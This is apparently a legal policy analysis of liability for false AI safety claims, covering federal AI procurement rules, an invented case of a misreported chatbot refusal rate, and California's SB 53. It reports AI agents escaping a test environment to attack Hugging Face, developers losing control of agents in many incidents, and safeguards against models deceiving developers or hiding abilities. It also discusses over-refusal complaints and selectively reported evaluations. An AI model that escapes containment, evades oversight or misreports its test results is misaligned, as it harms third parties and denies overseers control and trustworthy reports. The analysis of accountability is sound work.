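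The budget office had a point about paperwork, because a signed attestation that nobody checks may change very little inside a software company, particularly if the signer knows that nobody will look. The January 2025 order tried to fix that weakness by adding a check, but the government cancelled the check before finding out whether it worked. Dropping the common form may not save suppliers much paperwork if a company that sells to twenty agencies now has to answer twenty different sets of questions.

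Dropping the attestation requirement also removes the specific statement that a fraud suit needs and that most of the Illumina allegations lacked. A signed form saying that a software producer keeps its build systems separate gives a relator a definite claim to disprove. Agencies that still require the form will have that advantage, but any that ask for nothing will mostly have to rely on the contract and whatever the sales staff said.

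### Lying to the assessor

Liability is still needed when an outside firm assesses a company's security, because the assessor has to rely heavily on what the company provides. Federal agencies can generally use a cloud service only after it has gone through a security authorisation, and an accredited outside firm usually tests the service as part of that process. In December 2025 federal prosecutors announced the indictment of a former Accenture manager over the security of a cloud platform sold to the Army and other government customers.

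According to the indictment, the manager claimed in 2020 and 2021 that the platform had security controls it lacked, hid deficiencies from the outside assessors, and told others to conceal the true state of the system during tests and demonstrations. The charges were wire fraud, major fraud against the United States and obstruction of a federal audit. An indictment contains only allegations, and criminal charges require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the FCA's. Accenture said it had alerted the government after an internal review.

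If the allegations are right, the platform went through the kind of check that CMMC was supposed to introduce, and the assessors missed the problem because the people they depended on misled them. Georgia Tech's internal assessors had a milder version of the same difficulty when they took the IT staff's word for controls they could not verify. Assessors are harder to mislead when they choose which machines to inspect and run the tests without the company's help, but such assessments take longer and cost more.

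The threat of prosecution protects the assessor roughly as the FCA is supposed to protect a contracting officer who reads a posted score. The assessor is still better protected than the officer, because one person can type a false score into a database, while staging a false demonstration may take several colleagues, any of whom could later report it.

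## AI sold to the government: when a false evaluation result would be a false claim

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies what to ask of companies that sell them large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. A month later, it withdrew the common attestation form for software suppliers. The General Services Administration (GSA) then spent much of 2026 writing a contract clause for similar LLM purchases. AI developers now face requirements a little like DFARS 7012. They have to share a fair amount about how they test their models, but neither the budget office's instructions nor the GSA clause sets a score a model has to reach.

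### What federal buyers ask for

An executive order from July 2025 laid down two "Unbiased AI Principles", which require an LLM to be truthful when a user asks for facts and to be politically neutral. To carry out the order, the budget office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to put requirements based on these principles into every new LLM contract.

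Agencies must also request certain documents, including a model, system or data card, which is the developer's own summary of how it built and tested the product. Vought noted that cards often include "model evaluation scores on LLM benchmarks", but a developer can supply a card without them. An agency that wants more may ask for "results of bias evaluations conducted by the vendor" and the methods behind them, along with benchmark scores for qualities such as honesty and accuracy. This is the closest the memo comes to requiring evaluation results, and those results concern bias and accuracy, not whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

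Vought added that agencies "should explicitly identify" the relevant requirements "as material to eligibility and payment under the contract". He did not make this mandatory, and his stated purpose was to help agencies terminate a contract when a vendor refuses to fix a violation. Such a label in a contract would help an FCA plaintiff, but under *Escobar* it would not be enough on its own to establish that a requirement was material. The Department of Energy (2026) made the memo's terms mandatory in its own purchasing that May. The memo does not bind agencies buying for national security systems, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

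GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, and a narrower second draft followed in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the two in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA announced the final text on September 28, and Will (2026) described the changes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

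| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Any AI that a contractor provides or uses | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | LLMs that the government is buying |
| Truthful answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | The contractor must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy |
| Records of bias testing | Methods, on request | Methods, on request | Methods, on request |
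| A change that weakens safety guardrails | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| The government's own tests | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The final clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which lets agencies use it before GSA completes a formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

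Both drafts required a contractor to hand over "existing commercial documentation" on request, including known "limitations, truthfulness concerns, and performance metrics". The requirement covered only existing documentation, so a developer that had never run a test did not have to run one. The June draft also protected trade secrets (Crowell, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). A notice about weaker guardrails had to describe "the evaluation approach used" and any new limitations the contractor had found, but it did not have to include the scores.

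The change from "ensure" to "reasonable efforts" makes fraud much harder to prove. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) objected that no available LLM can guarantee truthful answers. Under the June wording, a developer would have broken its contract the first time its model invented a fact, and it could hardly have claimed not to know that this would happen. Every invoice could then have been challenged as a false claim. Under the final wording, a plaintiff has to show that the developer did not make a reasonable effort, which is difficult when every serious developer employs people to work on accuracy.

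GSA also cut most of the language on political neutrality. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the cut and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", but the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director was unsure exactly what that phrase means. It is hard for a company to make a knowingly false statement about a standard this unclear.

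The general promises in these texts are therefore of limited use in an FCA case. A plaintiff would do better with a specific number that the developer chose to report.

### An invented case: 99 percent on the card, 80 percent in the log

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to supply a federal agency with a chatbot. In January it gives its current model 500 requests for help breaking into computer networks. The model refuses 495, so the developer's card reports a refusal rate of 99 percent. Users complain that the model also refuses innocent questions, and in February the developer retrains it. The developer repeats the test with the same requests and grading, and the new version refuses only 400, or 80 percent. In March the developer attaches the unchanged card to its bid. It wins a one-year, $3 million contract to supply the new version and sends twelve monthly invoices.

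The gap is too wide to be due to chance, which would rarely move an 80 percent result on 500 requests by more than about 3.5 points. The new model complied with 100 requests and the old one with 5, so the new model is twenty times as likely to help an intruder.

The claims are the twelve invoices. If the developer had sold through a reseller, the claims would be the reseller's invoices, and the developer could be liable for causing the reseller to submit them. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) warns developers of this risk, at least where they know that their customer's work is subject to government requirements. The developer's liability would depend on whether it knew that a federal agency would rely on the card. The reseller would probably not be liable if it had passed on the 99 percent figure in good faith. The Coalition says that resellers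 have no access to a developer's internal tests, and the software trade group BSA complains that resellers cannot "flow up" the government's requirements to the developer.

Whether the card was false depends on its wording. If it gave 99 percent as the refusal rate of "the model offered under this contract", the statement was untrue when the developer made it. If it named the January version, the statement was accurate, and the government would have to argue that attaching it to a bid for the February version made it a misleading half-truth. The Georgia Tech settlement did not resolve much the same question about the campus score. The government would also plead fraud in the inducement, since the developer used the card to win the contract. If that succeeded, all twelve invoices would count as false claims.

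The February log is the government's best evidence of knowledge, but someone at the developer must have read it. The case is easy if the manager who assembled the bid had seen the 80 percent figure. If only the test engineers had seen it, the developer might rely on the rule from the Dell case against combining what different employees knew. A manager who knew about the second run but avoided asking for the result would be in a worse position, because that is deliberate ignorance.

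In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Fina and Suzor expect knowledge to be especially hard to prove in AI cases. They work at Miller Shah, a law firm that represents whistleblowers and stands to gain from a new field of suits, yet they spend much of their article on the obstacles. They worry that because even the people who build a model often can't explain its outputs, a company could argue that it did not know about a flaw. That is a good defence to a charge of hiding a bias that nobody had measured, but a poor one here, because a developer can know that its model helped with hacking 100 times out of 500 without understanding why.

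The timing of the second test also matters. If the developer ran it only after sending six invoices, those six would probably not have been knowingly false, but the six sent afterward would resemble MORSE's invoices after its consultant reported a score of -142. GSA's seven-day notice requirement might not apply, because it covers a change that weakens the guardrails. If the model had refused only 80 percent since the day of delivery, the developer's knowledge would have changed but the guardrails would not.

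### Whether the agency cared about refusals

Materiality is probably the weakest part of the government's case. The budget office's label covers requirements tied to truthfulness and neutrality, and a refusal rate for hacking requests measures neither. The government could answer that the agency had to request the card and that a false number in a required document is material. The developer would reply that the agency wanted the card to check for bias.

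GSA's drafting would help the developer. The March draft prohibited an AI system from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The developer could cite this as evidence that federal buyers wanted fewer refusals. GSA dropped the prohibition in June, and a buyer that objects to refusals in its own lawful work may still want the model to refuse a rogue employee. But a jury would at least hear that the government had wavered on whether it wanted refusals.

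The solicitation could settle whether the false figure mattered to the award. Vought's memo allows agencies to use a vendor's disclosures in comparing bids if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. If the agency had set a minimum refusal rate of 95 percent, the false figure would have decided whether the developer was eligible. If the agency never mentioned refusals and chose the cheapest bid, the developer could fairly say the number made no difference.

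The agency's later conduct would also affect whether the false result was material. The final clause lets the government run automated assessments of the model and suspend its use at any time. If the agency measured 80 percent itself and still paid the remaining invoices in full, the developer would have very strong evidence under *Escobar* that the false result was not material. If the agency never tested the model, it would be like the Pentagon officials who never verified Georgia Tech's score, and its failure to check should not excuse the developer.

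Fina and Suzor raise a broader objection: agencies knowingly buy AI that makes mistakes, so a court might find that the government had accepted the risk. They also describe a falsehood as material only if the government would have refused to pay, which is stricter than the statutory test. Under either test, an agency that accepted a failure rate of 1 percent has not accepted one of 20 percent. The objection is stronger against a vague claim, such as a promise of "high accuracy", because nobody can tell how much error the buyer agreed to.

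### When both numbers are honest

The invented case is unusually clear-cut because the developer ran the same test twice and changed only the model. In practice, a developer could truthfully report both 99 and 80 percent for a single model.

The choice of grading rule alone can change a model's reported refusal rate. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, flatly refuses 80, gives a general lecture on network security in reply to 19, and writes a working attack for one. A grader who counts the lectures as refusals will report a rate of 99 percent, while one who counts only the flat refusals will report 80 percent. Contractors who score their own cybersecurity have less discretion, because the Pentagon publishes a fixed weight for each control it scores. No comparable federal standard defines a refusal or specifies which requests to test. A developer that chose the lenient rule and believed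 it was right would have a defence much like that of the doctors in *AseraCare*, whose judgement was not false merely because other doctors disagreed.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model refuses a request 99 percent of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses 22 attempts in a row is 0.99²², or about 80 percent. A developer could report 99 percent per attempt while its security team, imitating a persistent attacker, recorded 80 percent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time and readily comply with others, but the two kinds of test can still produce very different figures for the same product. An agency reading the card would need to know which kind of test produced the figure.

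Differences in settings cause a similar problem. A developer may test its model behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the agency may then switch the filter off because it interferes with staff who study malware. The 99 percent refusal rate was true of the product as the developer configured it. GSA's final clause requires contractors to provide guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how the agency configures the LLM, so the developer's instructions would be important evidence. If the developer had warned that the model refuses fewer dangerous requests without the filter, the case against it would be very weak.

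Selective reporting is harder to defend but may still be literally true. A developer could run five tests, get results between 80 and 99 percent, and write that its model "refused 99 percent of harmful requests in testing". A plaintiff would call this a half-truth. The developer would reply that no contract required it to report every test, which would be correct under the texts in force in 2026. The plaintiff's argument is strongest if the omitted tests were more realistic than the reported one and staff had said so in writing.

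Developers also replace their models often, so a card that was accurate at the time of the award may be out of date by the third invoice. The June draft required 30 days' notice before a planned replacement of the LLM, but that notice doesn't include the new model's refusal rate. Fina and Suzor add that the disputed model may no longer exist in the same form by the time of a lawsuit, because models retrain on new data. This is a smaller problem for most chatbots than they suggest, because a developer normally trains a version, freezes it and later replaces it, so it could keep a copy for investigators. It would also have to keep the filters and instructions that ran alongside the model, and a company that expected no lawsuit might not do so.

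An agency could remove most of these difficulties by specifying the test set, version, settings, number of attempts and grading rules in the contract, and by requiring the developer to report every run. The developer's answer would then be nearly as easy to check as an assessment score. Neither the budget office nor GSA told agencies to do this for safety tests.

Under the final clause, a prime contractor can help show compliance by collecting attestations from its subcontractors, some of which may be model developers. A plaintiff could use those attestations too. The Coalition told GSA in August that the major LLM providers do not issue such attestations for individual contracts, and it suggested relying on their published security certifications instead. If providers keep refusing, the clause will produce few specific statements by the companies that have the test results.

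### What the government could recover, and what a dollar changes

Suppose the agency in the invented case has to spend $200,000 on an extra filter to make the chatbot as safe as the developer promised, and a court accepts that sum as the agency's loss. The government could instead argue that it would never have bought the product, so its loss was the whole price. The table shows both theories, and the second theory again if the developer had charged one dollar for the year and sent a single invoice.

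| Contract | Government's loss | Tripled | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million, loss is the cost of the filter | $200,000 | $600,000 | $771,696 to $943,428 |
| $3 million, loss is the whole price | $3,000,000 | $9,000,000 | $9.17 million to $9.34 million |
| $1, loss is the whole price | $1 | $3 | $14,311 to $28,622 |

A developer has a commercial reason to offer agencies a low or even nominal price, because agency staff may come to depend on the product. GSA encourages discounts through its OneGov programme. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports that in October 2026 a small Maryland company agreed to give agencies significant discounts on software licences and pilots until the end of September 2028.

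It would also remove most of the reason to sue. Even a relator who received the maximum 30 percent share of the highest penalty would get only about $8,600 for risking her career. Her lawyers could recover their fees from the developer if they won, but few would spend years on a case they might lose. If the developer charged nothing, there would be no request for money and so probably no claim under the Act.

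The government could still argue that it lost more than it paid, using the difference-in-value measure it proposed in the Aerojet case. If the chatbot was worth $3 million as described and $2.8 million as delivered, the loss under that measure is $200,000, whatever the agency paid. The developer would answer that a buyer who spent a dollar cannot have lost more than a dollar. That answer has some intuitive appeal, and a court might well accept it.

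A low price doesn't protect the developer forever. If the agency renews at the full rate while the developer is still relying on the old card, the new invoices are claims for much larger sums. An engineer fired for objecting could also sue for retaliation, and her damages would depend on her salary, not the contract price.

### Whether anyone has sued

O'Melveny predicts that statements about an AI system's "capabilities, accuracy, or limitations" could become the basis of an FCA claim. The firm defends companies against FCA suits and sells advice on avoiding them, so it has an interest in making the risk sound serious. When it gave examples in March 2026 of enforcement over exaggerated statements about AI, it had to use actions under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission had obtained $1 million from a company that said its AI could make websites accessible to disabled people, and the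 Securities and Exchange Commission had charged two investment advisers with misleading statements about their use of AI.

The closest FCA example in O'Melveny's article is a health-care case about software prompts that allegedly pushed doctors to record lucrative diagnoses. That dispute was about the billing the software led to, not its maker's claims about its performance. Fina and Suzor do not cite an FCA suit over an AI developer's claims about performance or safety either, though a relator may have filed one that is still under seal.

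O'Melveny also argues that the lack of detailed federal rules on AI helps plaintiffs because they can propose their own theories of what was improper. That may make it easier to start a suit, but the cybersecurity plaintiffs did best when they could point to a clause, a list of controls and a number. If a developer had promised only "reasonable efforts", a relator would have to supply both a standard and evidence that the company missed it.

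Federal AI contracts are worth enough to attract lawyers. Fina and Suzor put the contracts' potential value at $4.6 billion in fiscal 2023, up from $356 million a year earlier, and O'Melveny says federal spending on AI is approaching $10 billion.

### Statements that have nothing to do with government money

The most important limit is that the FCA covers AI developers' false statements only when the government's money is at stake. If the invented developer had published its 99 percent figure on its website and sold the chatbot only to banks, the same lie would not have violated the Act. The lie also would not have violated the Act if the developer had used the model only inside the company, however dangerous the model was. Whether those statements can be punished depends on other statutes, such as California's frontier AI law.

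Government purchasing brings some of developers' public statements under the Act. Agencies must now request a model card from every company that offers them an LLM, and it is easier for a developer to send the one it has already published than to write another. An evaluation result published for researchers and journalists can then become part of a federal bid. An engineer who knows that the result is wrong would have a case if the agency relied on it and paid more than a nominal price.

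The developer can avoid that risk without improving its tests. Vought's memo does not prescribe what a card must contain, so the developer can send the agency a shorter card with no refusal rates. Or it can qualify each figure until the card commits the developer to very little. Fear of liability might therefore make some cards more accurate but others less informative.

The Act also measures harm by the government's losses, which fits AI poorly. If the agency's chatbot helps an intruder break into a hospital, a court would not triple the hospital's losses, because they are not the government's. The invented developer's liability would depend on its contract price and the number of its invoices. Neither has much to do with how dangerous it is for a model to help with one hacking request in five.

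## California's frontier AI law and its suit against OpenAI

A developer that publishes a false evaluation result can break state law even if it never bills the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has prohibited certain false statements about AI safety since January 2026. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over its assurances about how it tests models, but the state seems to have relied mainly on older laws.

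### What SB 53 requires of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

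A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could apparently lower a standard to suit a release and tell the public weeks later.

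When a large developer releases a new model, it also has to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. The developer has plenty of room to choose what a summary includes, but the law still requires more than federal buyers do, since they accept a card with no scores. Because publication is mandatory, a large developer in California isn't allowed to avoid the risk of making a false statement by publishing nothing.

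SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

Because the exception requires reasonableness as well as good faith, SB 53 covers some careless mistakes that the FCA doesn't. Suppose a developer's test script counts crashed runs as refusals, and the developer publishes the result without anyone checking the script. California could argue that this was unreasonable, even if the developer believed the result.

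However, the ban covers fewer subjects. The hypothetical developer that reported a 99 percent refusal rate might escape it because its test used requests for help breaking into computer networks. The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, not those it helps a person commit. The state would have a much easier case if the false figure concerned requests about nerve agents, or if the developer had promised a specific refusal rate in its framework.

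SB 53 also leaves "materially" undefined. A judge in an FCA case can ask what would have influenced the government's decision to pay. When there is no payment, a judge first has to decide whose decisions count, and regulators, customers and the general public may care about different results.

### Penalties and enforcement

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is less than one day's revenue for any company subject to the penalty. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a developer that repeats one false result in a system card, a blog post and an interview may have committed one violation or three. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the first ban on false statements, but the penalty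 section doesn't mention them.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

| | False Claims Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Those material to a claim for federal money | Those about catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's framework |
| State of mind | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | None specified, but an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
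| Maximum payment | Three times the loss, plus up to $28,619 per claim | $1 million per violation |
| Who can sue | The Justice Department or a relator | The attorney general |
| Whistleblower's reward | 15 to 30 percent of the recovery | None |
| Protection from retaliation | Employees, contractors and agents | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |

The attorney general's exclusive power to seek the penalty matters most when the office is busy or lacks the expertise to judge a technical complaint. The office has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. If the office declines a case, a whistleblower can't do what Markus did against Aerojet and pursue the penalty alone.

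### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and chief executive Sam Altman said it was the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In that framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model rated high until it has put safeguards in place, Fortune (2026) reported. Some of those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

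The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against such behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

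OpenAI based that belief on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts, because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

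OpenAI published its reading of the framework in the safety report that accompanied the model, so it did not invent the reading after someone complained. Under *SuperValu*, that would count in its favour in an FCA case. But OpenAI could have clarified the framework before the release, and it published the narrower reading only when it needed it.

The good-faith exception would give OpenAI only limited help. It protects statements, such as the company's remark that it was "confident in our compliance", but does not apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework. If the framework did require the missing safeguards, OpenAI would have violated that duty even if it had honestly misread the framework, though the penalty might be small.

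The case is complicated because OpenAI applied the high rating as a precaution. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high threshold. A less cautious company could have given the same model a lower rating and avoided the argument. MORSE's candid assessment exposed it to liability in much the same way.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty over the release appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

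An outside group could make this accusation within about a week because it had two public documents to compare. Nobody outside the Pentagon could have checked Georgia Tech's score this way, because it was in a closed database. But comparing documents only reveals contradictions between them. If OpenAI had misreported the results of its autonomy tests, the Midas Project would have had no way to know.

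### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The agents were supposed to be working inside a closed testing environment. Hugging Face said they had accessed five customer datasets. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

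California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured its users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that the company instead left out or removed safeguards during its experiments, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

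Some of these assurances are easier to disprove than others. "Robust" monitoring is close to the marketing language that Judge Engelmayer dismissed as puffery in the SolarWinds case. A promise of constant oversight would be more specific, and OpenAI's own account is good evidence against it. The company says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. But "constant oversight" is Bonta's paraphrase in the opening pages of the complaint, so a good deal will depend on OpenAI's exact words.

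Bonta also compares what OpenAI told investigators with what it told the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap is damaging, but it doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI said anything false. Its public statement would have been untrue if it presented the 27 as the full list. If it offered them only as examples, the state would have to argue that a partial account misled people, as Shubb thought Aerojet's might have. The two counts may also use different definitions of an incident.

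The attorney general had little other information. His office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint says that OpenAI responded to the office's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

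California had to ask OpenAI for most of the evidence against the company. A relator would have changed that, as in the Georgia Tech case, where the Justice Department began its investigation with evidence from two insiders.

### What OpenAI answered

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI's steps since the attack included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

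Aerojet's similar argument about its industry did not persuade Shubb, and it fits this case even less well. If every laboratory struggles to contain its agents, OpenAI's technical failure may be more forgivable, but OpenAI would also have had a reason not to promise the public that testing was secure. The statement Boone quotes doesn't address whether the earlier assurances were true.

### Why California used older laws

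The caption of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute but not SB 53, and neither Xinhua nor Boone reports a claim under SB 53. The suit might still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and a plaintiff can show that a practice is unlawful by proving that it violates another statute.

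SB 53 was in any case poorly suited to the attack itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most categories of incident require a death, an injury or mass harm that the law counts as catastrophic. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The theft of five datasets does not clearly fit any of these categories.

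The ban on false statements does not depend on a reportable incident, so it might still apply. OpenAI's assurances about monitoring could count as statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, because a model's escape from its developer's control is one of the three listed dangers. But the state would have to connect general remarks about security to an event that could kill dozens of people or cost a billion dollars. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to make that connection or prove that the company knew its statements were false. Courts ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public.

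The penalty is much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each misled user instead, a million users would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. Courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged practices, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change them. Such an order could cost the company more than SB 53's penalties.

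The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement, so the state could win on it without the court deciding whether the assurances about testing were true. Public nuisance covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, and Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. OpenAI could reply that the July attack hit a single company.

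Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, had filed a similar suit four days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants and seeks a court order rather than money. Such suits partly make up for the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce SB 53. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, though the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to the practice as such a loss. They cannot collect civil penalties, so nobody will sue to get a share of one.

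OpenAI had asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the extra staff, technology and review committees would burden smaller companies and protect established ones like OpenAI. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned the governor against overburdening small developers. The change would impose real costs, but it would also help expose false statements, because if developers had to report each such incident to the state, someone could compare their public count with the state's.

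### A victim instead of an insider

The case against OpenAI moved quickly. Bonta sued less than four months after the company announced the attack, whereas Georgia Tech's relators waited a year and a half for the Justice Department to join their suit. A visible attack gives investigators a date and a victim, and it creates public pressure. But the alleged falsehood came to light only after someone had suffered the harm that monitoring was supposed to prevent.

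In most of the cybersecurity cases, an employee reported the missing controls without waiting for a breach. If Bonta is right about the warning signs, someone at OpenAI could perhaps have reported them in June or early July. The complaint quotes current and former employees on the danger of losing control of AI, but in its opening account, Hugging Face, not an employee, raised the alarm about this attack.

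SB 53 would have protected an employee who reported such signs if their job involved the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or that the company has violated SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

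An employee dismissed after making a report can sue and recover lawyers' fees. Once they show that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, which is a heavier burden than most employment law places on employers.

The weak point in SB 53's whistleblower protection is its definition of a covered employee. The definition almost certainly includes an engineer who runs dangerous-capability tests, but it might not include someone like Fowler, the engineering director who exposed Raytheon's missing security plan. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, but an outside evaluator who works under contract may have neither protection. SB 53's list of protected reports does not include reports to journalists.

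### Whether to pay AI whistleblowers

Neither SB 53 nor the main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would pay anyone for reporting. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would forbid retaliation against AI workers nationwide, including independent contractors, and offer reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. A separate 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward tips about AI chip smuggling. An engineer with evidence of a false safety claim can already seek an award from the Securities and Exchange Commission if the same claim misled investors.

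The main argument for rewarding whistleblowers is that only insiders can compare a published result with the log behind it. Protection against retaliation at best restores what the employee had before. The studies of corporate fraud suggest that money brings more insiders forward, and an AI engineer who may have to give up a high salary and company shares needs more encouragement than most.

A share of SB 53's penalty would be a small reward for a whistleblower. Relators in the recent cybersecurity cases received about 18 percent. The same share of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty for one violation would be $180,000, or $108,000 if a lawyer takes 40 percent. California would have to prove about thirteen violations at the maximum to pay an employee as much as Philip Root received from ILC. A legislature that wanted to copy the FCA's reward would therefore also have to raise the penalty or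 set a minimum payment.

A true *qui tam* provision would also let the employee sue when the attorney general does not. California already has a similar law for labour violations. Under its Private Attorneys General Act of 2004, workers can sue an employer for penalties owed to the state, even if the employer has no government contract, and since a 2024 reform they keep 35 percent. A state law of this kind would also avoid the objection in *Zafirov*, because Article II concerns the powers of the president.

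The main danger is litigation over trivial errors. Employers complained for years that the same labour law encouraged it, and the 2024 reform lowered the penalties for those that had taken reasonable steps to comply. Lawyers would find plenty to dispute in AI frameworks too. An employee who read OpenAI's framework the way the Midas Project did could have sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, and a court might have spent a year interpreting the words "in conjunction with" without determining whether the model was safe.

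Such a suit could also expose dangerous information. The evidence might include a method for getting past a model's safeguards, or a test result showing that the model can help make a weapon. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests partly for this reason. Sealing the complaint would offer some protection, but a private law firm would still see it, and it would eventually reach a public courtroom.

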